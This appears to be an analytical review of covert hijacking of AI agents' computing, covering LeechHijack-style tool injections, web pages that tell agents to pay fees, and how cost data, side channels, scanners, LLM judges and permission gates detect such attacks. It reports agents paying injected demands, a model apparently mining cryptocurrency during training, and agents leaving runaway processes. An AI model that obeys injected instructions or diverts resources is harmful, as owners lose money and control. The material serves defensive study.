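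Attackers have already put instructions for agents on public web pages. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site presented as documentation for a Python library. Text hidden from human visitors tells agents that they need a 3-dollar licence and how to pay for it by card or cryptocurrency. The same operator had ten code repositories linking to similar sites. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* also reports real-world cases of web-based injection.

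Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, and tested it on the page in a sandbox with 26 models. The agent paid when running on four of them: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama 3. The researchers had deliberately set no spending limit and let the agent decide when to use its tools, so an agent that has to ask before paying would probably be safer.

No real agent is known to have paid. The cryptocurrency wallet on the page had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the page requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. The page also displayed its demand to human visitors, so even a payment of the requested amount could have come from a person.

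Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the demands of 1 to 5 dollars might be kept small to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit. A covert hijacker would keep the extra tasks small for the same reasons.

However, money is a more obvious target than computing for anyone who can get instructions to an agent. One 3-dollar payment is worth about 340 of the extra tasks priced above, and the attacker can spend it on anything. Stolen data may be worth even more. Taking computing does have the advantage of leaving no separate payment on the owner's statement. Zscaler found that attackers use web pages to reach agents, but its findings give little reason to think the attackers want answers worth a few cents.

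### Have injected agents mined cryptocurrency?

Criminals have installed cryptocurrency miners on servers that run AI software, but the documented cases don't involve an agent following an injected instruction. CrowdStrike describes an attacker who exploited a flaw in AI-related server software at one of its customers. The attacker used the compromised process to download and run a mining program, then deleted the folder it had come from. This was an ordinary break-in that didn't depend on the server's connection to AI.

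Darktrace's *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface* describes a cryptocurrency miner on an AI gateway, a server that passes requests on to models. Before the miner appeared, the server received many remote login attempts from outside addresses. Darktrace considers these a plausible way in but could not confirm that any succeeded. There is no evidence that anyone got in by manipulating an agent.

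Symantec's honeypot recorded a closer case. A day after the attack agent's instructions arrived, a request from another address asked the model to decode a string described as a command to run. The string contained a script that installs a Monero miner and was apparently written for servers that handle video from smart cameras. Symantec captured the script without running it, so this was at most an attempt.

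A working attack of this kind seems quite possible. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, agents ran an outside script, and an attacker could have made that script a cryptocurrency miner. But there appears to be no confirmed case of an injected agent or a malicious skill running a miner on a real owner's machine.

### Computing diverted without an attacker

Agents can also use computing resources in ways their owners didn't intend without any outsider being involved. In a technical report, researchers linked to Alibaba say that ROME, an agent model they developed, mined cryptocurrency during training on graphics cards meant for that training, although this wasn't part of any of its tasks. They investigated after a firewall raised alerts about the network traffic.

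The account is short and comes from the developers. Without access to the records, outsiders can't rule out another explanation, such as an intruder on the training servers. If the developers are right, the agent took computing resources from their owners without instructions from an outside attacker.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with email accounts and shell access, reports that agents responded to short-lived requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition and left them running. A forgotten process can use processor time for weeks without benefiting anyone. Unexplained activity on a machine may therefore come from a badly finished task rather than an attack.

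### How strong is the evidence of absence?

The lack of a confirmed covert hijacking is only weak evidence that none has happened. To confirm one, an investigator would have to find the extra task in an agent's records, trace it to an outsider, and show that the owner's work had finished normally. Few owners would pay for that to explain a loss of $7.80 a month. A single malicious tool could affect thousands of people without any of them losing enough to complain.

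The low return is a better reason to think such attacks are rare. At current prices, someone who controls a popular tool can probably make more by stealing credentials through it, and someone who only wants to use a model can buy stolen access cheaply. This argument is weaker for attackers who want to hide who is using a model. It is also weaker when the agent controls graphics cards or a large budget, because a single job can then be worth as much as thousands of small answers.

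## Can it be seen in cost, time or power data?

A single extra task is usually too small to stand out in the cost or duration of one run. An owner who compares a few hundred similar runs may see it in the token counts, but would need many thousands of runs to see it in the running times. Power and radio measurements can reveal an unexpected program on the owner's own machine, but not an unexpected question that a model answers in a provider's data centre.

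### Why a single run reveals so little

The number of tokens an agent uses typically differs by a factor of two between identical runs of the same task, and Bai and colleagues also found extreme cases in which one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), which repeated each task ten times, warns that a difference of around 10% on a single task may be noise.

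*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) provides the most useful measurement of this spread, based on 2,700 runs of a coding agent using the model Kimi K3. The runs covered every combination of five programming tasks, twelve versions of each task's description and three levels of reasoning effort, with 15 repeats of each. The typical spread between repeats was a factor of 1.34, so if a task usually costs 1 dollar, about two thirds of its runs would cost between 75 cents and 1.34 dollars. An extra task as large as the one LeechHijack gave DeepSeek on GAIA, 7.8% of a normal run, would raise the usual cost to 1.08 dollars.

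The owner also has to know what a task ought to cost. Spending rose by 29.7% on average when a full task description was cut to a short statement of what the user wanted, far more than one extra task would add. When Smékal predicted the cost of a new task from the other four, the prediction was typically wrong by 161%. A single trial run costing 11 cents reduced the error to 36%. Even then, a budget had to be 1.9 times the prediction to cover the actual cost in 90% of cases, so an outsider could add a lot of work without exceeding it.

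Asking the agent to estimate its own token use doesn't solve this. Bai and colleagues found that models' predictions correlated only weakly or moderately with their actual use (0.39 at best) and were systematically too low.

### How large was an extra task compared with normal variation?

Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for LeechHijack. They ran each user task five times without the attack and found the interquartile range of the token counts, which contains the middle half of them. Then they divided the number of tokens one extra task used by the distance from the median to the top of that range.

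| Type of tool | Extra task as share of the margin |
|---|---|
| Browser automation | 11.6% |
| File systems | 22.8% |
| Research and data | 55.2% |
| Developer tools | 85.7% |

An agent using a browser may visit two pages or ten, so its normal costs vary widely and one more question makes little difference. The margin for hiding extra work was much smaller with developer tools, and a second extra task in the same run would have exceeded it.

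The researchers conclude that a single extra task is statistically indistinguishable from normal noise. This is fair for one run, but a quarter of normal runs lie above the interquartile range, so staying inside it is an easy test to pass. With developer tools, the extra task moves a run from the middle of the distribution almost into the most expensive quarter. One such run would not be proof of hijacking, but fifty in a row would look very odd. The limits of the range are also only rough estimates, because they come from five repeats.

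The attack is even harder to detect from running time. LeechHijack added 3.02 seconds on average, or 3.33%, while DeepSeek's normal browser tasks on GAIA took an average of 182.1 seconds, with a standard deviation of 115.5 seconds. The standard deviation overstates how much the time for any one task varies, because it mixes short tasks with long ones, but an owner who watches only the overall average faces the same mixture. With the OWL framework, GAIA runs were faster under attack, taking 265 seconds instead of 305.

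### What pooling many runs can show

Random differences between runs partly cancel out in an average. If individual runs have a standard deviation of s, the average of n independent runs has a standard error of s/√n. Suppose a hijacking shifts the average by d, and the owner wants the shift to equal three standard errors, so that chance alone would rarely produce it. Then

d = 3s/√n, which gives n = (3s/d)²

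For running time, s is 115.5 seconds and d is 3.02 seconds, so n is about 13,200 runs. For tokens, d is 7.8% of the mean in the DeepSeek example. The factor of 1.34 between repeats corresponds to a standard deviation of about 30% of the mean. If s is taken as 40% of the mean, to allow for some variety in the tasks, n is about 240 runs.

Someone who runs an agent ten times a day would need 24 days to collect 240 runs and more than three and a half years to collect 13,200. A company with 1,000 runs a day would collect 240 in about six hours and 13,200 in about two weeks.

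The token result depends heavily on how similar the tasks are and how large the extra task is. The last column of the table below uses LeechHijack's headline average of 18.6%.

| Standard deviation of normal runs | Runs needed for a 7.8% shift | Runs needed for an 18.6% shift |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the mean | 130 | 23 |
| 40% of the mean | 240 | 42 |
| 100% of the mean | 1,480 | 260 |

These numbers are minimums, because when the expected shift equals the alarm threshold, random variation leaves the measured shift below it about half the time. To catch the 7.8% shift about five times in six, the owner would need enough runs for that shift to equal four standard errors, which is about 420 runs at a 40% spread. If the extra task appears in only half of the runs, the average shift is halved and the owner needs four times as many runs.

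The calculation also assumes that the owner knows the normal average exactly. If the owner has to estimate it from a sample of clean runs, each sample needs about twice as many runs, or roughly 480 clean ones and 480 new ones in the 240-run example. The clean runs must come from before the attack started. An owner who starts keeping records only after installing a malicious tool will count the extra work as normal. If the tool stays harmless until many people have installed it, careful owners could record clean runs before the attack starts.

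The hardest assumption to satisfy is a stable mix of tasks. A new model, a rewritten system prompt or a month of harder work can change average token use by more than 7.8%. According to *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), the cost of a completed software feature varies about 2.5-fold between harnesses, even when the model and feature are the same. An owner who sees the average change therefore still has to find the cause.

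### Why totals should be split by tool call

Pooling data from several runs doesn't work if the attack doesn't raise total token use. In LeechHijack's GAIA tests, Qwen and Gemini used fewer tokens under attack than normally, so an owner looking for an increase would not have found one. But an owner would need only about six runs to detect Qwen's 50.8% increase on GPQA at a 40% spread.

Bills can be similarly misleading. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took more turns to work out what was missing.

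A more promising approach is to record how many tokens the agent uses after each tool's results. Suppose a run of 113,906 tokens consists of ten model calls of equal size. The extra task, which is 7.8% of the whole run, is then 78% of one call. If the spread per call is also 40%, the formula gives between two and three observations instead of 240. Real calls differ in size because the context grows during a run, and checking dozens of tools separately will produce more false alarms, but the gain could still be large. LeechHijack also makes the agent call the same tool again to get the result it originally needed, so a date formatter that is suddenly called twice per table would be suspicious even if the total bill had fallen.

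Some proposed systems keep such records for other reasons. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a gateway between the agent and its resources that records each model call's actual token use in a central ledger. Tool calls that use no model tokens have separate limits on their number, duration and data size. The gateway looks for anomalies using fixed rules instead of another model. It is designed to stop resource exhaustion, so a small extra task could stay within every limit. The owner could still use the ledger's figures for a closer comparison.

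No published study appears to have tested whether tracking resource use by tool call catches a covert hijacking. The method would need a trustworthy record of which call caused which use. Even then, that record would show only that the agent did more work after a tool's reply, which could equally happen because the reply was complicated.

### What spending alerts miss

Most owners will monitor costs through an alert that compares spending with a fixed limit. This works well against the sudden bills that stolen access keys produce. Crystal Morin of Sysdig, who recommends limits on price and activity, told IT Brew that someone using 2 billion tokens a day may show up as a spike. But ten extra tasks a day, at 9,000 tokens each, use only 90,000 tokens, less than a twenty-thousandth of that amount.

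Hijacking is especially easy to hide in monthly cost totals. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a company that spends about $22,500 a month and has an alert set at $25,000. A thousand abnormally expensive queries could go through without triggering the alert. The paper recommends setting an alert for any query that costs more than 5 cents and recording which user or session caused each cost.

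In the paper's example, however, 5 cents is the average cost of a query, so the alert would also flag many ordinary queries. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms and still catch the attacks the paper describes, which make a query 10 to 100 times as expensive. It would do little to catch an extra task that adds between 8% and 29% to a normal run.

Defences against visible overload have the same gap. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares incoming queries with known attack prompts, then has a language model judge the rest. If an attack gets through and causes excessive output, the system analyses it and updates its defences. A covert extra task wouldn't trigger that analysis, because the model still answers the question at ordinary length.

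Any alert also depends on a reasonable estimate of normal spending, which many companies don't have yet. According to LB.ua, John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said that now is the best time for hackers to slip unnoticed into companies' accounts and servers, because businesses are only starting to work out how much AI they will use. He was talking about intruders, but the same uncertainty would help a malicious tool go unnoticed. If a company's use grows by 10% a month as more staff try agents, a single increase of 7.8% will look like less than a month's growth.

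### Listening to the host's radio emissions

An attacker who takes over the machine that runs an agent can also falsify its logs. *ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on those logs by measuring the faint radio waves that processors and memory give off. Different activities produce different patterns. Compressing a log file, for example, uses the processor, memory and disk in a different rhythm from querying a database.

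ClawGuard uses two radio receivers about 2 centimetres from the machine. It divides each recording into half-second windows, classifies each as background, normal work or attack, and combines the results into one verdict. The researchers trained it on 12,232 recordings of 16 normal activities and 22 attack activities.

On its main test of 11,800 recordings, ClawGuard caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1.16% of the normal recordings. At that rate, a machine that produced 1,000 normal recordings a day would cause about 12 false alarms daily.

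Gan and colleagues found a serious weakness in this result. One of the two frequencies they had chosen partly reflected how the operating system changes the processor's speed, rather than a stable difference between kinds of work. They surveyed a wide band of frequencies, picked a better pair, 80 and 800 megahertz, and collected new data. ClawGuard now caught 90.3% of attacks but raised false alarms on 30% of clean background recordings, with an overall accuracy of 88.3%. This test included only 14 of the 22 attack types because data filtering removed the others.

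The signals also drift between recording rounds. In one data set, they carried about 18 times as much information about the round in which a recording was made as about what the machine was doing. The researchers corrected for temperature and other changes between rounds, but say that ClawGuard still transfers poorly to other devices or days without recalibration. Methods that learn only normal behaviour and flag anything unusual did little better than chance, because normal activities were very diverse and many attacks resembled them. ClawGuard therefore needs examples of attacks in advance.

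ClawGuard's main limitation in detecting covert compute hijacking is where the work happens. If a tool gives the agent a geography question and the agent uses a commercial model, the provider's hardware computes the answer. The owner's machine sends some text, waits, and calls the tool again, much as in any other step. ClawGuard has a better chance of detecting an injected instruction that runs a script on the host, if the script's pattern differs enough from normal work.

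### What a graphics card's power use can show

Graphics cards have built-in sensors for power, temperature, memory use and how busy the card is. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine such measurements once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of card. Their classifier distinguished model training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. When they disguised the training in ways the classifier had not seen, accuracy on the hardest cases fell to between 43% and 87%.

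Research like this is meant for governments or cloud providers that want to check what a card's operator is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) proposes an external current probe because a dishonest operator would control the software that reads the built-in sensors. In a covert hijacking, the operator is the victim and has no reason to falsify the readings, so the built-in sensors are good enough unless the attacker has enough control of the machine to alter what they report.

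An external probe can be very accurate when a card is permitted to do only a few kinds of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from one card and built a monitor using only examples of permitted work: idling and two stages of inference (using a trained model to produce answers). The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a typical delay of 3 seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

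Learning only normal behaviour worked in Kimpson's test but failed for ClawGuard, probably because three steady kinds of work on one card are much easier to describe than sixteen varied activities on a whole computer. Kimpson's test used a small model with 168 million parameters and did not include an attacker who adjusted the training to fool the monitor.

The record of normal work was also easy to contaminate. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all the training in one run where training shared the card with inference, and it raised no extra alarms on permitted work. If an owner recorded normal power use while a hijacked agent was already running jobs, the monitor could miss those jobs in the same way. Occasionally testing the monitor with a known unwanted job helps, but it can miss the problem. This monitor still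 flagged training that ran alone, so it would have passed a test that used only such a job.

If a card is supposed to be used only for answering questions, these methods could catch the kind of hijacking that Zeng and colleagues demonstrated on Lark, where an agent fine-tuned a model for an outsider. Cryptocurrency mining may also stand out. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) reports that a stand-in for a mining program drew 87.2 watts, twice the card's idle power, while the card reported that its processing units were 0% busy. An alert based on reported activity alone would have missed it, but none of the legitimate work tested combined high power with no reported activity. The test covered one stand-in program on one card, and a real miner may look different.

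None of these measurements shows who benefits from the work. Kimpson's monitor treats all inference as normal, so if an owner runs a model on their own card, it can't distinguish an injected question from the user's. The same problem arises if the owner regularly trains models and an outsider gets the agent to train one more. The owner could add up how long the card was busy, but would again have to spot a small increase in a total that already varies.

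### What network records can show

A malicious tool has to collect its questions and deliver the answers. If the tool runs on the owner's machine, both steps create connections that a firewall can record, as happened with ROME.

The amount of traffic is unlikely to reveal LeechHijack, because its questions and answers are short and its connections brief. The destination is a better clue. A date formatter has no obvious need to contact any server, so a single connection would justify a closer look. A search tool contacts servers all the time, so its owner could spot a suspicious connection only by knowing which servers the tool needs. Zhang and colleagues did not test network monitoring, so it is unclear how often it would detect the attack.

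If the tool runs on its developer's server, the owner can't see those connections. The question and the answer travel over a connection the owner has already approved, and someone has to read them to tell them from normal traffic.

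## Can it be found by inspecting code or transcripts?

Two security scanners failed to tell the LeechHijack tool from a clean one. A language model that read the full record of each run did much better, and at its best caught 96% of hijacked runs while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. If hijackings are rare, though, most alarms will be false even at that rate.

### What MCP-scan checks

Zhang and colleagues ran two scanners, MCP-scan and MCP-watch, on their tool. They describe both as static analysis of source code, which means checking a program without running it. This description is accurate for MCP-watch but not for MCP-scan.

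According to Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), MCP-scan connects to each installed server and retrieves its tool descriptions, the short texts an agent reads to learn what each tool does. It searches these for hidden instructions, including text in one tool's description that changes how the agent uses another tool. It also stores a hash, or short fingerprint, of each description so that an owner can see whether a developer has changed it since they approved it.

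LeechHijack's extra task arrives in a tool's result, not its description, so MCP-scan had nothing to find. The scanner's only warning was a false alarm about "dangerous words" in a calculator's description. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the mathematical symbols, but the description also contains the word "IMPORTANT" in capitals, which could equally have triggered a check for text meant to steer the agent.

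The scanner now belongs to the security company Snyk, and installing the old package installs Snyk's Agent Scan, according to Rubinlake's *Agent Scan Assess*. Snyk's version also checks skills, but for MCP servers it still works from the descriptions. It does not store or log the results of tool calls, where LeechHijack's question would appear. To get the descriptions from a local server, it has to start the server, so scanning an untrusted tool means running it, which Snyk recommends doing in a sandbox.

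The blog post *MCP-Scan* (2025) mentions a separate proxy mode that checks for injected instructions during live sessions. This mode would at least be running when the extra question arrived, but Zhang and colleagues report no test of it.

*A2M* tested a different defence, paraphrasing tools' descriptions and other metadata, and found that some risk remained. Paraphrasing the description would probably help even less against LeechHijack, because that attack doesn't depend on the description's wording.

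### Why MCP-watch gave both tools the same result

MCP-watch reads source code from a public repository or a local folder. Its documentation, on Socket's *mcp-watch* page, lists eleven categories of problem, including exposed access keys, hidden instructions, dangerous data flows and excessive permissions. None of the categories covers a tool that gives an agent unrelated work.

The scanner raised 13 warnings about the clean tool, 10 high-severity and 3 medium-severity. It raised the same numbers about the LeechHijack version, in the same categories: four for prompt injection, three each for tool mutation and server spoofing, two for protocol violations and one for access control. Zhang and colleagues regard several of the warnings about the clean tool as false positives. An owner who rejected every tool with 10 high-severity warnings would have rejected both versions.

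The backdoor is hard to recognise because many ordinary tools also keep a log, contact a server and return text from it. The extra questions are on the attacker's server, so a scanner can't find them in the code. A rule that flagged any tool that returns text from the internet would also flag every search tool.

A careful reviewer might still notice something wrong, such as a date formatter that returns text from a server instead of dates. Zhang and colleagues assume that a code review would miss the backdoor because it looks like normal code, but they tested this only with the two scanners. They did not ask a programmer or a language model to read the code and explain what each part was for.

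### Code the owner cannot see

If a tool runs on its developer's server, the agent's owner cannot scan its code. MCP-scan can still retrieve the tool's description, but a LeechHijack tool's description is harmless. Even if the developer publishes source code, the owner cannot check that the server runs the published version.

A scan can also go out of date. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol gives an agent's software no way to verify that a tool is unchanged since the owner authorised it. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) similarly notes that a server may behave quite differently after an audit. Both papers appeared before the July 2026 revision of the protocol.

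MCP-scan's hashes reveal when a tool's description has changed, but not when the tool behaves differently behind the same description. In LeechHijack, even the tool's code can stay the same, because the questions come from the attacker's server.

### Asking a second model to read the transcript

The attacker can hide the tool's code, but the attacker's question has to enter the agent's context, and the answer has to leave in a tool call. A complete transcript of the run therefore contains both.

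Zhang and colleagues had a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, read the logs of finished runs and answer true or false. One question was whether there was evidence of a backdoor attack through tool calls, and the other was whether the agent had strayed from the user's task in a way that wasted resources.

| Question | Agent's model and framework | Hijacked runs caught | Clean runs cleared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
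| Backdoor? | Qwen, OpenManus | 96.1% | 95.1% | 0.96 |
| Backdoor? | Gemini, OpenManus | 68.6% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Backdoor? | Qwen, OWL | 38.6% | 91.2% | 0.52 |
| Backdoor? | Gemini, OWL | 39.6% | 94.1% | 0.54 |
| Backdoor? | Average | 60.7% | 95.1% | 0.71 |
| Strayed from task? | Qwen, OpenManus | 100% | 6.9% | 0.68 |
| Strayed from task? | Gemini, OpenManus | 99.1% | 27.5% | 0.73 |
| Strayed from task? | Qwen, OWL | 100% | 31.4% | 0.74 |
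| Strayed from task? | Gemini, OWL | 100% | 10.8% | 0.69 |
| Strayed from task? | Average | 99.8% | 19.1% | 0.71 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of hijacked runs that the judge catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct). It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and reaches 1 only if precision and recall are both 1.

The two questions have the same average F1 but suit very different uses. The backdoor question missed about four in ten hijacked runs and rarely flagged clean ones. The question about straying caught nearly every hijacked run but also flagged about four in five clean runs. Judging by the scores, about half the test runs were hijacked. A judge that flagged every run would then have an F1 of 0.67, so the second question's score of 0.71 is only slightly better than that.

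Many of the second question's false alarms may have been reasonable answers. The prompt told the judge to look for irrelevant tool calls and unnecessary steps, which are common even without an attacker, so a judge that correctly found them in a clean run would still have been marked wrong.

The backdoor question's detection rate fell to about 39% for both models with OWL, where several agents exchange messages. Zhang and colleagues think the complicated record hides the signs of the attack. The framework can't be the whole explanation, because the judge also missed almost a third of the hijacked Gemini runs in OpenManus.

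The percentages suggest about 100 hijacked and 100 clean runs in each row. With so few runs, the perfect score on clean Gemini runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The test also used only one judge model, from 2025, and one kind of extra task, random exam questions. These are relatively easy to notice in the middle of a file search, and work closer to the user's own subject would presumably be harder to identify. A newer judge might do better on both kinds of task.

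### What an alarm means when hijacking is rare

In real use, far fewer than half of an owner's runs are likely to be hijacked. If the true share is 1%, 10,000 runs would include 100 hijacked and 9,900 clean ones. With the backdoor question, the judge would flag about 61 of the hijacked runs and about 485 of the clean ones. Only about 11% of its 546 alarms would be correct.

The question about straying flags all 100 hijacked runs, after rounding, and about 8,000 clean ones. Only about 1% of the runs it flags are hijacked, which is hardly better than picking runs at random.

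In general, if h is the share of runs that are hijacked, t the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of clean runs that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are correct = ht / (ht + (1 − h)f)

| Runs hijacked | Backdoor question, average | Backdoor question, best case | Strayed from task, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 11% | 17% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 58% | 69% | 12% |

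Nobody knows the value of h, but 1% is probably an overestimate for most owners, since no case has been confirmed outside experiments. If h were 1%, the backdoor question's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 4.9% to about 0.6% for half of its alarms to be correct.

But a hijacking tool is likely to act more than once, so an owner can count alarms by tool instead of investigating each one. Suppose a tool hijacks every run in which the agent uses it. At the average rates for the backdoor question, 20 such runs would produce about 12 alarms, compared with one for 20 clean runs. At the lower OWL rates, they would produce about eight, compared with one or two. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge always finds a harmless tool's results suspicious, that tool will also have a high alarm count. Counting helps less with the question about straying, because the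 judge would flag all 20 hijacked runs but also about 16 of the clean ones.

Counting also makes it unnecessary to check every run, which would be expensive. In the earlier five-call example, reading the finished transcript once with Sonnet 5.5 would cost about 10 cents, while the injected question and answer cost the owner at most 2.4 cents. Checking every run could therefore cost the owner four times as much as the attacker was taking. Using a cheaper judge model or checking one run in twenty would reduce the expense.

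### Is the attack "practically undetectable"?

The abstract of the LeechHijack paper calls the attack "practically undetectable by existing code auditing or runtime monitoring frameworks". The evidence on code auditing comes from two scanners, one of which doesn't read code. The evidence on runtime monitoring is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared token use with its normal variation, but their tests of defences did not include any existing runtime monitor.

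In one set-up, the paper's own judge, a general-purpose model with a short prompt, caught 96% of hijacked runs, which contradicts a broad reading of the claim. The claim may still hold as worded, because it is limited by the word "existing" and the researchers devised this check themselves. A later passage summarizes the results better than the abstract does, calling direct detection "highly effective" but saying that auditing the transcript is not precise enough to use alone.

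The judge also works only after the run, when the owner has already paid for the extra task. This hardly matters if the theft is a few cents and the owner then removes the tool, but it matters more if the agent has spent a day training someone else's model. AlignmentCheck, one of the defences tested on ResourceHijackBench, instead compares an agent's actions with its user's request while the agent is working.

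### Reading the model's activations

Some detectors examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes one called AcMAS, which monitors groups of cooperating agents.

1. The owner runs the agents on clean tasks. For each reply, AcMAS records the activations in the model's last layer at the final token.
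2. It scales these lists of numbers to the same length and averages them. The average represents normal behaviour.
3. For each new reply, it calculates 1 minus the cosine similarity between the reply's activations and the average. The result is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.
4. If the result exceeds a set threshold, AcMAS flags the agent. It can then shift the activations back towards the average and have the model write the reply again.

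AcMAS achieved F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.95, with false-alarm rates of 4% to 7%. The best comparison method, which analyses the pattern of messages between agents, averaged 0.72 when the agents worked in fixed rounds and much less when they didn't. About 50 clean runs were enough to set up AcMAS, and its checks added less than 1% to the model's running time.

None of the tests involved diverted computing. The attacks used misleading text, manipulated tool results and false memories. In one example, which resembles LeechHijack in form, a user asks for a note about a budget, and the tool's result includes a request to give a stranger permanent access to the user's smart lock. But a model may process that harmful request quite differently from a harmless exam question.

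An unrelated question might still produce unusual activations, but so might ordinary work when it changes subject. AcMAS performed worse on a new type of task and recovered after the researchers added clean examples from that task. An agent that formats dates in the morning and researches tax law in the afternoon could cause a similar problem. *Get My Drift?* (Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), which Xu and colleagues cite, used activations to detect models drifting from their task. Such drift is closer to covert hijacking than misinformation is.

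False alarms would also accumulate, because AcMAS judges each reply separately. If each clean reply had an independent 5% chance of causing a false alarm, a clean run with ten replies would have about a 40% chance of causing at least one.

AcMAS needs access to the model's activations, so an owner can use it with an open model on their own hardware but not with a commercial model accessed over the internet. The provider of a commercial model could run such a check but would need examples of each customer's normal work. Xu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could evade AcMAS by changing the agents' activations gradually.

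### Early warning for backdoors split across agents

A detector that works during a run could stop an attack before it finishes. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tests this on an attack that divides a hidden program among several tools. Each tool returns its genuine result with an encrypted fragment of the program attached. The agents ignore the fragments and complete the user's task. After the run, a separate component collects the fragments from the agents' memory, decrypts them and executes the program.

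The researchers recorded 2,082 runs with five open models. The hidden program ran in 428 of them. In another 553, the agents received fragments but the attack failed, and the remaining 1,101 had no fragments. The researchers trained a classifier on simple statistics of the text, such as its length and how random its characters looked.

The classifier flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, typically with twelve steps remaining. It wrongly flagged 1.1% of the runs without fragments. It flagged 27.6% of all runs in which the program never ran, because these included failed attacks, about 80% of which it flagged. Most owners would want to know about failed attacks too, so the 1.1% figure is a better guide to how often the classifier would waste their time.

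This success depended on the encryption. Encrypted text is long and looks random, so it stands out from a normal tool result. When the researchers rewrote the fragments as ordinary words, the classifier caught 65.2% of attacks at a false alarm rate of about 1%. Without any measure of length, it caught 44.4%. A classifier that used only the content of the text, trained on tools that return weather, news and map data, caught none of the attacks when tested on database searches.

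The hidden program in these experiments was a harmless stand-in, and the researchers did not test programs that divert computing power. An attacker could presumably use the same method to deliver a program that does calculations on the owner's machine. LeechHijack instead uses a short, readable question that the agent has to understand, so a classifier that looks for long or random-looking results would probably miss it.

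Fernandez Arias and colleagues also tried monitors that look for bad behaviour, and these failed. AgentDoG, a model trained to judge the safety of agents' actions, flagged 91.8% of all runs. Of two small general-purpose models, one caught about 1% of the successful attacks. The other caught 56%, but fewer than one in five of its alarms were correct. The researchers say the monitors failed because the agents' reasoning was normal at every step, so there was no bad behaviour to find. A hijacked agent in LeechHijack behaves differently, because it stops to answer someone else's question. These failures are therefore weak evidence about whether AgentDoG or a similar monitor would catch a covert hijacking.

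## Can it be prevented by checking who may use which resource?

ResGate, a defence that checks who is making a request, reduced the success rate of attacks on the agent OpenClaw from 84.1% to 23.6% and left authorized work almost unaffected. But it checks only the initial request, so it would miss an extra task that a tool adds later. Budgets and call checks could act at that later point, but the published tests of them covered wasted tokens or unauthorized payments, not work done for an outsider.

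### Who is the work for?

Many defences check an agent's action, or the text that prompted it, for signs of harm. This can catch a command that deletes files, but not a training job on a graphics card, because the job is the same whether the owner or a stranger requested it. Telling the two apart requires information about who requested the job and who will get the trained model. Checking the agent's own permissions doesn't help, because an agent tricked into misusing its access (a "confused deputy") still has permission to run the job.

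Zeng and colleagues tested three existing defences on ResourceHijackBench: a prompt policy, which adds a fixed set of resource-safety rules to the agent's instructions, and the two monitors mentioned earlier, AgentDoG and AlignmentCheck.

AlignmentCheck, part of the LlamaFirewall package, is not well suited to the benchmark because it checks for departures from the user's request, and in the benchmark that request comes from the attacker.

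### How ResGate works

ResGate, which Zeng and colleagues designed themselves, first works out what a request asks for and then decides whether the requester may have it.

1. The harness supplies the requester's authenticated identity. A claim in the message, such as "I am authorized", doesn't count.
2. A language model reads the request and fills in a short form. It states whether the request involves a valuable resource, which of the benchmark's six categories the resource belongs to, what the requester wants it for, and what kind of action this requires. The kinds include reading a status, consuming the resource, transferring it and changing it.
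3. If the form says that no valuable resource is involved, the request goes straight to the agent.
4. Otherwise, ordinary program code looks up the category and action in a fixed list of permissions. The list says what anyone may do and what particular users may do.
5. The code refuses the request if the requester lacks permission, if the category or action is unknown, or if the form is unreadable. It also refuses if the model still hasn't produced a form after three retries.

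Neither the model nor the agent's tools can change the list, so a message may mislead the model in step 2 but cannot give its author new permissions.

ResGate refuses "when in doubt" only in a narrow sense. Its code ignores the confidence that the model reports with its answer, so a wrong answer with low confidence counts as much as any other.

The code also ignores the stated purpose, so ResGate checks who is asking and what kind of action they want, but not who will benefit. If the list lets a colleague run jobs on the company's graphics card, he can use it to test official code or to train a personal model.

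### Results on OpenClaw

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of authorized tasks the agent completed. Material and energy are the benchmark's two computing categories.

| Defence | Attacks, all | Attacks, material | Attacks, energy | Authorized tasks, all | Authorized tasks, material | Authorized tasks, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 76.9% | 93.9% | 90.4% | 85.3% | 93.3% |
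| AgentDoG | 83.0% | 76.0% | 91.3% | 85.9% | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| Prompt policy | 57.1% | 42.2% | 68.9% | 64.6% | 60.7% | 68.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 55.1% | 65.1% | 57.0% | 65.4% | 74.0% | 68.7% |
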